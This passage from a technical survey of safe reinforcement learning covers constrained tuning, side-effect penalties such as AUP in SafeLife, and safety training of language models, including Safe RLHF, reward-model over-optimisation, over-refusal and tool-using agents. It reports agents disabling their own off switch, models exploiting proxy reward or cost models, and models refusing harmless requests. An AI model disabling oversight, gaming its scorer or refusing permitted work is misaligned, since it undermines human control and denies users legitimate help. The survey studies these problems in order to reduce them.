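Final cost also doesn't measure the harm the agent caused while learning. In another comparison, P3O, which gradually raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with PID updates on five of eight tasks, but had the largest total violation during training on seven of them. On a task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, its average excess during training was larger than the limit, although the finished policy met the limit.

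### How far ahead to look

One extra step of look-ahead can matter a lot, as with the pipe that bursts on the fourth step in a row with more than 10 units of pressure. Suppose 12 valves are open, each adding one unit, and the pressure has been above 10 for two steps. The agent can prevent a burst by closing one valve now and another on the next step, if neither sticks. If it does nothing now, the pipe survives the next step but must burst on the one after. A two-step look-ahead would detect this danger, but a one-step look-ahead would let the agent do nothing.

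Looking further ahead takes more computation and relies more on the learned model. If the model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, about 5% of five-step simulations contain a mistake, compared with 26% of 30-step simulations. Such mistakes can hide real dangers or cause false alarms that slow learning.

Kwon and colleagues predict cost only one step ahead. Using an adaptive λ instead of λ = 0 on the four-legged robot reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 21.0% to 18.4%, but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23. The short look-ahead may have contributed to this increase, but they didn't compare it with a longer one.

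A shield's safety margin also trades learning speed against safety. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a safety layer for robots that restricts movement near a boundary. Lower values of a setting called β make the margin wider. The original layer slowed early learning partly because it also restricted movement away from the boundary. Restricting only movement towards the boundary made learning significantly faster, and the safety guarantee still holds if the model and constraints are correct.

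### Network size and data per update

A larger cost critic can distinguish more situations, but usually needs more data to do so reliably. None of these studies tested how network size affects safety. In *CRAX*, the cost critic has five layers of 256 units and the policy has four layers of 32. For the simplest robot, that is about 280,000 parameters for the critic and 5,000 for the policy. Spoor and colleagues gave both networks two layers of 512 units.

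Collecting more data per update lets the agent measure its cost more accurately. Suppose the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30. The average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7, so a policy that exactly meets a limit of 25 could easily appear to have a cost of 18 or 32. Using 80 episodes halves the error, but an unsafe policy then runs for 80 episodes before λ changes.

An off-policy agent can reuse stored data for several updates, which reduces the experience it needs but can reinforce errors in the critic. Li and colleagues made one update per environment step, while experiments in an earlier paper on one of the methods they compared used 20. The earlier experiments also used more informative cost signals, such as the robot's actual speed instead of a 0 or 1 for breaking the speed limit. Neither setup isolates the effect of reusing data.

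The order of training tasks can matter too. Tomilin and colleagues trained some agents on easier versions of a task before the hardest one, without increasing the total data. This helped most methods in the reaching task but none in the goal task. When they started from a policy trained without a cost limit, all but one of the methods failed to meet the limit in the reaching task, so an early focus on reward can make a policy harder to correct.

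### What may not carry over to combinatorial tasks

Most of this evidence comes from continuous control, where a robot can change its speed or direction slightly, so a small change in λ can have a small effect on behaviour. In the valve plant, where one extra open valve can make a setting unsafe, a small change in λ might make the policy switch between two very different ways of operating.

The same entropy coefficient may not work as well in the large plant either. The largest possible entropy is 3.0 for a choice among 21 actions and 13.9 for a choice among 2^20. With a coefficient of 0.02, the largest bonus per step therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.28, which encourages randomness more strongly.

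Many of the robot tasks assign a cost as soon as the robot touches a hazard or breaks a speed limit, so they are little help in choosing a discount factor or look-ahead for a production schedule that fails hours after a bad decision. Kwon and colleagues' grid world has discrete actions, but only a few.

### An order for tuning

None of the experiments covered here compares orders of tuning. A reasonable approach is to start with the settings that define the safety problem, then adjust how the agent gathers data and learns. A few short runs with fixed values of λ can first give a rough estimate of the return-cost frontier. Testing three values for each of seven settings, one setting at a time and with five runs each, takes 75 runs, so this tuning is best done in a simulator.

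| Order | Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost limit used in training | The agent does almost nothing | Finished policies often exceed the real limit in new tests |
| 2 | Cost discount factor and look-ahead | Predicted cost stays low until just before an accident | Cost predictions stay noisy, or the shield blocks many safe actions |
| 3 | Exploration rate | The agent settles early and leaves useful actions untried | Random actions cause most of the accidents |
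| 4 | Data per update | Measured cost jumps although the policy has barely changed | An unsafe policy runs for many episodes before any correction |
| 5 | Learning rates of the policy and critics | Reward is still rising steadily when training ends | Reward suddenly collapses, or critic predictions swing |
| 6 | Learning rate of λ | Cost stays above the limit while λ rises slowly | λ and cost swing, or cost stays far below the limit and reward is poor |
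| 7 | Size of the cost critic | It misjudges dangerous states even in its training data | It is accurate on its training data but not on new data |

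## What happened when side-effect avoidance moved from small grids to a large environment?

Every method covered so far needs someone to define the cost, so the agent in the earlier example could still vent product into a nearby stream if nobody had counted that as harm. Some researchers have therefore tried penalizing disruption in general, which doesn't require a list of everything the agent might damage. One such method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), began in 2019 with tables in tiny grid worlds. In 2020 its developers replaced the tables with neural networks and tried it in a far larger environment, where it still reduced side effects but behaved differently than it had in the grids.

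In this section, λ is the weight on the side-effect penalty. The designer chooses it in advance, unlike a Lagrange multiplier.

### How AUP measures disruption

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that damage tends to obstruct many goals at once. A broken vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may therefore also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

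The designer supplies N auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent learns a Q-function Q_i for each. It uses these only to measure how much an action changes its prospects compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

This is the form used in 2020. The 2019 version divides by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) instead of by N.

Suppose the pressure in the valve plant is high, and the agent can either close valve 7 or vent product into the stream. One auxiliary goal is to fill a tank with clean water from the stream, and the other is to keep valve 7 open. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

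| Action | Reward | Q-value, clean water | Q-value, valve 7 open | Average change | R_AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Close valve 7 | 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| Vent into the stream | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3.0 |

Venting earns more reward, but the agent closes the valve instead when λ is between 0.27 and 16, because closing is easy to undo. If λ is above 16, it does nothing.

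AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and in the 2019 tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled theirs.

But penalizing gains has a drawback. Suppose the pipe would burst if the agent did nothing, reducing both auxiliary Q-values to zero. Closing valve 7 would then change them by 8.75 on average, so R_AUP would be −0.4 for preventing the accident and 0 for allowing it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) describe the same problem in *SafeLife 1.0* with a self-driving car, which might treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive choice.

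### Tables and random goals in small grids

The 2019 experiments used five grid worlds, each with one possible side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck. Each trial had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned a table for each goal over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and acted at random in the first 4,000.

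This agent behaved well in four of the five grids. It failed the off-switch test because the formula compares only one step, and the effect of disabling the switch appeared later. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. As few as five random goals were enough. With λ above 1, the agent never reached its target, because reaching it ended the episode and any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals.

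Tables of this kind soon become too large. A grid with 50 states and five actions needs 7,500 entries for 30 goals, while the small valve plant would need 660 million. A neural network would not help much with goals that assign every state an independent random reward, because it could not use the reward in one state to predict the reward in a similar one.

An earlier penalty, relative reachability, grows even faster with the number of states. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state x from state s as γ^k if the agent needs k steps to get there, and as 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

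(1/|S|) Σ max(0, reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x)),

where s is the agent's state and s′ is the state it would be in if it had done nothing. This measure increases with the amount of damage. A simpler test of whether the agent can return to s′ would treat one broken vase and a hundred broken vases alike.

The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other. There are 2,500 pairs for 50 states, but 1.1 trillion for the small valve plant. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation isn't feasible beyond grid worlds, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

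The choice of comparison state also mattered. Comparing the present with the starting state led the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Comparing the present with a world where the agent had never acted led it to rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to be broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing on that step avoided both problems, and AUP uses this comparison too.

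### SafeLife

SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Depending on the task, it earns reward for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random.

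*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes SafeLife as having billions of states, which is an understatement. The agent sees the 25 × 25 cells around it, and even if each cell could only be alive or dead, those 625 cells could form about 10^188 patterns.

Green cells have no effect on the reward, but their patterns are fragile. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The score is an earth mover's distance, the least total effort needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, and destroying it adds 1. Disturbing a whole pattern typically adds about 4, and an agent that causes no side effects scores 0.

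Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. Penalizing an agent for touching green cells during training would teach it to avoid them, but it wouldn't show researchers how the agent treats things that have no explicit penalty.

A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects in levels without spawners, but also lowered performance. In a removal task with spawners, it made the agent destroy new yellow cells to restore the original board. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91% of the maximum. With λ = 1.5, the agent completed only 1% of the task.

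### The 2020 solution, step by step

Turner and colleagues replaced the random rewards with a single auxiliary goal that a network could learn. Training took 5 million steps on most tasks:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what the number should mean.
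3. A Q-network learned for 1 million steps to predict how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
4. The researchers froze the Q-network and trained a new policy with PPO for 3.9 million steps on R_AUP, while raising λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

Increasing λ slowly lets the agent learn the task before the penalty becomes strong. If λ is too large too soon, the agent learns to do nothing.

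The autoencoder fixes the problem with random goals because its output depends on patterns in the image. Similar boards tend to get similar numbers, so the Q-network can generalize from boards it has seen to boards it hasn't.

### Results on four tasks

The researchers compared AUP with plain PPO and with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They trained each agent on sets of eight levels and averaged the results over 18 runs. They tuned the settings on the first task in the table and used the same settings for all four tasks.

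| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward | Simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
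| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, but the simple penalty did better in two of the three tasks without spawners. Without spawners, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells comes close to measuring the side effects directly. The case for AUP is strongest in the last task, where the board changes on its own. AUP also penalizes an action less if the agent can easily reverse it, so the agent could push crates aside and put them back later.

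Another version had no autoencoder and used a random weighted sum of the image as its auxiliary reward. Near the spawners, it cut side effects by 48% and matched AUP's reward, although one sentence in the paper describes its performance there as extremely poor. Elsewhere it reduced side effects only slightly. Compressing the image therefore seems to have helped, but not equally on every task.

The extra networks made training slower. AUP took 8 hours of graphics-processor time per run and PPO took 6.

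### What changed when the settings changed

Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on the first task. Side effects tended to increase with 16 levels, 32 levels or a new level in every episode, but even AUP's worst configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO for each number of levels. When the image was compressed to a single number, reward also fell as the number of levels increased, perhaps because one number can't describe so many different boards. When every episode used a new level, compressing the image to 16 numbers reduced side effects considerably without reducing reward.

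With most numbers of levels, however, keeping more numbers led to more side effects. The resulting auxiliary goals were harder to learn, which presumably made the Q-networks less accurate. Their errors don't cancel out in the penalty, because it uses the absolute value of the estimated difference. If an action changes nothing but the estimated difference has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average penalty is about 0.8, so the agent is penalized for a harmless action.

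In the small grids, using more auxiliary goals had reduced side effects. In the larger SafeLife environment, one goal worked well but four or eight worked poorly, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspect that one goal can be enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve.

Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) describes a similar "inaction trap", in which agents trained only on a penalty, with no reward for the outcome, completed none of their tasks in any run.

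The sweep also casts some doubt on the 28% in the table. With the default settings on the same task, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects and 98% of its reward. Results varied with the randomly generated set of levels, which may explain the difference.

### Did the penalty speed up learning?

On the first task, PPO took about 2 million steps to reach its final reward. AUP began learning the task only after 1.1 million steps, but it caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps on the task itself, and then overtook it. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might have acted as reward shaping, which would be surprising because shaping normally requires some knowledge of the task.

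However, the penalty is not potential-based shaping, because it is never positive and so can't cancel out over an episode. It can change which policy is best, as intended. If it also speeds up learning, this may be because it discourages random destruction, which can spoil the patterns the agent is trying to build.

The version without the autoencoder gives mixed evidence. It used the same kind of penalty but earned less reward than AUP on the first task and about as much as AUP near the spawners. A better test would compare AUP's penalty with one of the same average size that is unrelated to the agent's abilities.

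### What the experiments left open

Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, so the results don't show how well it would avoid side effects on new levels. This limitation matters more because side effects increased with the number of training levels.

AUP also does not make training safe. The agent first takes 100,000 random steps, then needs another million to learn the auxiliary Q-function, all without a side-effect penalty. Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open problems in negative side effect minimization* that this warm-up makes AUP unsafe when it is first used in the real world, and that values learned in a simulator might be wrong there.

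The method also needs an action that does nothing, which some environments don't have. It can miss harm that doesn't affect the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's options, not other people's. In the valve example, the penalty on venting came entirely from the clean-water goal. If no auxiliary goal had involved the stream, the agent would have vented into it without penalty.

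### Follow-up work to 2026

A SafeLife study from later in 2020 did test agents on new levels. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a separate "safe agent" only to avoid side effects. They then trained the agent for each task to minimize

task loss + β × distance,

where the distance measures how far its action probabilities are from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without further training, even from levels without spawners to levels with them.

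On 100 levels outside the training set, SARL generally matched a method that subtracted a side-effect penalty from the reward. In a removal task on changing boards, the penalty method caused few side effects but failed to complete the task, while SARL succeeded. These results may overstate how well both methods perform, because the researchers used the same 100 levels to select the best policy from each training run. SARL trains its safe agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, so it requires a measure of harm that AUP was designed to work without.

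Other work stayed with small problems. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. It leaves a more reliable neural approximation of that reward and tests in more complex environments to future work. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) returned to 20-step episodes and 20 random auxiliary goals. In that experiment, removing the absolute value from the AUP penalty did not change the agent's behaviour. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and states that the thesis offers no method that reliably stops agents from seeking power.

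Some later methods keep only parts of AUP. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares each action with doing nothing, but penalizes only negative effects. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) drops auxiliary goals and learns the penalty from people's feedback, which again requires some of the human effort AUP was meant to avoid.

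The closest successor, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), replaces the auxiliary Q-functions with scores from separate evaluators. It also adjusts λ during use, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after a harmless one, much as the gradient rule adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. In a text-based adventure game, the method reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with similar reward. The long-run guarantee on that rate requires a known harmless action in every state and feedback on whether each action did harm.

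None of these studies repeats the 2020 experiment in a larger environment or tests its neural version of AUP on levels the agent has not seen.

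## How do these problems appear when language models are trained for safety?

Harmful text can take countless forms, so developers of language models can't list them all in advance. Instead, they often train a second model to imitate people's judgements of harm and use its score as the cost. Training then runs into the problems described so far, including inaccurate cost estimates, limits that hold only on average, and agents that stay safe by doing nothing.

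### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes writing an answer as an MDP. The state is the user's prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so each action has only one possible result. The reward comes only at the end and is not discounted.

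With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The model generates one token at a time, like the autoregressive policy for the valves, so it doesn't need to compare whole texts. But nearly every text it processes is new, so its behaviour depends on how well the network generalises from similar ones. Engineers can also treat a whole answer as one action, as *CPGD* (2025) explains, so the episode lasts a single step. Adding a cost turns the problem into a CMDP, as in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025).

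Unlike the valve agent, which started with no knowledge, a language model has learned from a large body of text before its safety training begins. It gives most of its probability to sensible sentences, so it doesn't have to explore 10^5000 texts at random. It may also have learned to give dangerous instructions, and safety training has to make such answers rare without making the model's other answers worse.

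Harmful answers during training usually hurt nobody, because they go only to scoring models and paid annotators. The harm comes later, when people use the finished model, and some of them will look for prompts that get around its training.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model R then learns to give each answer a score so that

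P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time.

A single preference judgement combines helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to judge the two separately. Annotators agreed with each other in 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

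The harm judgements train a cost model C. For a pair in which people judged A more harmful than B, the training loss is

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B)),

where s is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The last two terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. If C(A) = 2 and C(B) = −1, the model gives a 95% probability that A is the more harmful of the two and an 88% probability that A is harmful at all.

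### Safe RLHF, step by step

Safe RLHF was the first method to combine RLHF with a CMDP. One round goes as follows:

1. The current model writes three to six answers to each prompt. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence and privacy. They then rank the answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness.
2. The researchers train the reward model and the cost model on these judgements.
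3. The language model writes new answers, and the two models score them. PPO-Lagrangian then updates the language model, with two critics that estimate how each token contributed to the final scores.
4. The program adjusts λ, using a moving average of the cost.

The rule for λ is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average cost − d),

where d is the cost limit. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.05. Because λ changes by a proportion of itself, it never reaches zero.

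Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They set d to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the next two. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these prompts to the training data.

On the researchers' test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. People also compared the models' answers directly, and Elo ratings based on these comparisons put the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

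Each round also brought new prompts and newly trained scoring models, so these figures don't show how much the adjustable λ contributed. Another experiment compared the adjustable λ more directly with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Training with the lowest and highest weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but Dai and colleagues found that they still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

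### Keeping the model near its starting point

A language model trained only to maximise the reward model's score may find texts that score well but read badly. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier in CPO, and β is the penalty's weight. This penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model, while CPO's trust region applies to each round separately.

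In practice, as Bista explains, programs estimate the penalty for each token as

β [ log π(token) − log π_ref(token) ].

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the penalty for choosing it is 1.39β, or about 0.14 when β = 0.1.

Safe RLHF subtracts half the penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. If K is the sum of the log differences over an answer, the combined score is

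[ (R − ½βK) − λ(C + ½βK) ] / (1 + λ) = (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − ½βK.

The pull towards the reference model therefore stays the same however large λ becomes.

The best policy under the penalty has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above every other answer. With β = 1, the best policy gives the bad answer 0.27% of the time. With β = 0.2 this rises to 13%, and with β = 0.1 to 96%.

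The same arithmetic applies to a rare answer that really is better by 1 point, so a large β protects the model from errors in the reward model but also slows and limits its improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as moving the model far enough to improve its behaviour while staying in the region where the reward model is reliable.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

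Reward-model over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. This happens because training selects the answers that the reward model overrates most, just as the agent prefers actions whose costs are underestimated.

Measuring this with people would be expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for them. Researchers train a smaller proxy to imitate the gold model, train the language model on the proxy's scores, and track how the gold model scores the language model's outputs.

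*Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied which of the proxy's errors matter most, for example by reversing its ranking of only the best answers or only the worst. Errors among high-reward answers harmed the policy most. The policy could look acceptable near the reference model, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the proxy's errors on those answers have increasing influence.

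Changing the penalty during training can help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that gradually lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy worked better still. Safe RLHF similarly uses the model from each round as the reference for the next.

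However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't fix the faulty reward model. It adds that some recent large training runs dropped the penalty because learning to reason may require moving far from the starting model. Another option is to check the proxy during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares proxy and gold scores on 10% of training samples and concludes that frequent checks reduce proxy reward that the gold score doesn't support.

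### Average harm and the harm of each answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as a limit on the cost of every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the average cost because the stricter version was hard to enforce. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that a model can meet the average limit and still give harmful answers. If two answers have costs of −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 although the second answer is harmful. A limit of 0 ruled out every unsafe step in the valve plant because the cost there was never negative, but a learned cost can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

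RePO replaces the cost C with max(0, C), so a safe answer can't offset a harmful one. The table shows results for Alpaca-7B. SACPO limits average cost and learns directly from preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

| Method | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
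| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

RePO was the safest by both measures, but GPT-4 still judged 28% of its answers unsafe. The cost model was used both to train RePO and to evaluate it, so RePO may have learned to exploit the cost model's errors. GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, which may have been harder, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

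A limit can also apply to something between the average over all answers and each single answer. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on the average of the worst answers to each prompt. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Their method, RAD, sorts both models' costs, subtracts each of the trained model's costs from the reference cost of the same rank, and averages the differences, counting negative ones as zero. Training has to make this average at least 10.

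The basic version of RAD can still let the worst answers get worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are −5 and 5, and the trained model's are −30 and 10. Subtracting the trained model's costs from the reference model's gives gaps of 25 and −5. RAD counts these as 25 and 0, so the model passes with an average of 12.5. A version that counts only the worse half would reject this model. Chittepu and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for the case where no rank has become worse.

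They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, averaged over three runs. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each model's answer less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

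| Model | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst answers only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, more weight on worse answers (exponential) | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Using the whole range of costs didn't clearly help unless the worst answers counted for more. Counting only the worst answers produced the highest share of safe answers, but the resulting model was less helpful than the one trained with Safe RLHF. The exponential version was about as helpful as the Safe RLHF model. On HarmBench, the advantage of counting only the worst answers was smaller than the variation between runs.

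### Testing the model before release

Most of the harm occurs after training, so a developer can test the finished model and refuse to release it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds this test into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, first trains the model under a stricter constraint, which limits the average cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation. It then runs the model on prompts held back from training and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, HC-RLHF returns no model.

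For example, suppose the limit is 0, the test uses 4,000 prompts, and the costs have a standard deviation of 10. With 90% confidence, the bound is about 0.2 above the measured average, so a model with an average of −1 passes and one with −0.1 fails.

The researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, GPT-4 judged 100 pairs of answers. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, a difference that is borderline statistically significant. In one run at each of five cost limits, both methods met the three loosest limits, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest.

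To check the guarantee, the researchers repeated training 30 times with a smaller model and an allowed failure rate of 10%. None of the models exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate would be below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the guarantee.

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so it doesn't correct that model's mistakes or limit the harm of any single answer. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

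### Over-refusal

A language model can keep its cost low by refusing to answer, just as the valve agent can keep every valve closed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to generalisation from harmful training prompts. If words such as "drop" and "inject" appear mostly in harmful training prompts, the model may learn to refuse requests that contain them, even though they are ordinary terms in database programming. In much the same way, penalties made the valve agent less likely to open the relief valve.

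Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data did not stop the model from refusing too often. Adding harmless prompts that contained the same trigger words gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness.

Researchers measure over-refusal by checking how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses 250 handwritten prompts from XSTest and 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench that a language model generated. With 250 prompts, a measured refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines over-refusal and harmful answers together, because a model can reduce one by increasing the other. The main experiments on HC-RLHF and RAD measured helpfulness but included no over-refusal test.

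In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained models that write out their reasoning before answering. They argue that a model which avoids thinking about dangerous interpretations can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one that sounds similar. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and safety in the final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

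When both rewards applied to every token, the reasoning became far more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, and the answers became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards made training stable. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, had the best balance between safety and refusals among open models of its size, and performed about as well as an earlier model with seven billion parameters. Its reasoning can still contain harmful instructions, so a developer would need to hide it from users.

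### Agents that use tools

Some language models can also use tools to search databases, run programs or send messages. The tools' outputs become part of the state, so the model can no longer predict with certainty which state will follow its action. If the tools act on real systems, training itself can cause harm.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) gives language-model agents separate scores for task completion, attempted forbidden side effects and over-refusal. A failed task counts as over-refusal only if the record shows that the agent wrongly treated something as unsafe or forbidden. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains an agent on whole sequences of actions, with refusal as one of its options. Another language model judges each sequence, because there is usually no record of the correct action at every step.

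That method uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) shows that this division can interfere with λ.

Suppose reward and cost vary independently and by the same amount within a group. If the program subtracts λ times the cost from the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation, the weight on reward is 1/√(1 + λ²) and the weight on cost is λ/√(1 + λ²). Raising λ from 3 to 9 then raises the weight on cost only from 0.95 to 0.99, but cuts the weight on reward from 0.32 to 0.11. With several costs, raising one multiplier would also shrink the weights on the others. Constrained GRPO avoids this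 by standardising reward and cost separately before combining them. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, it met its constraints more closely than the alternatives and kept or improved task performance.

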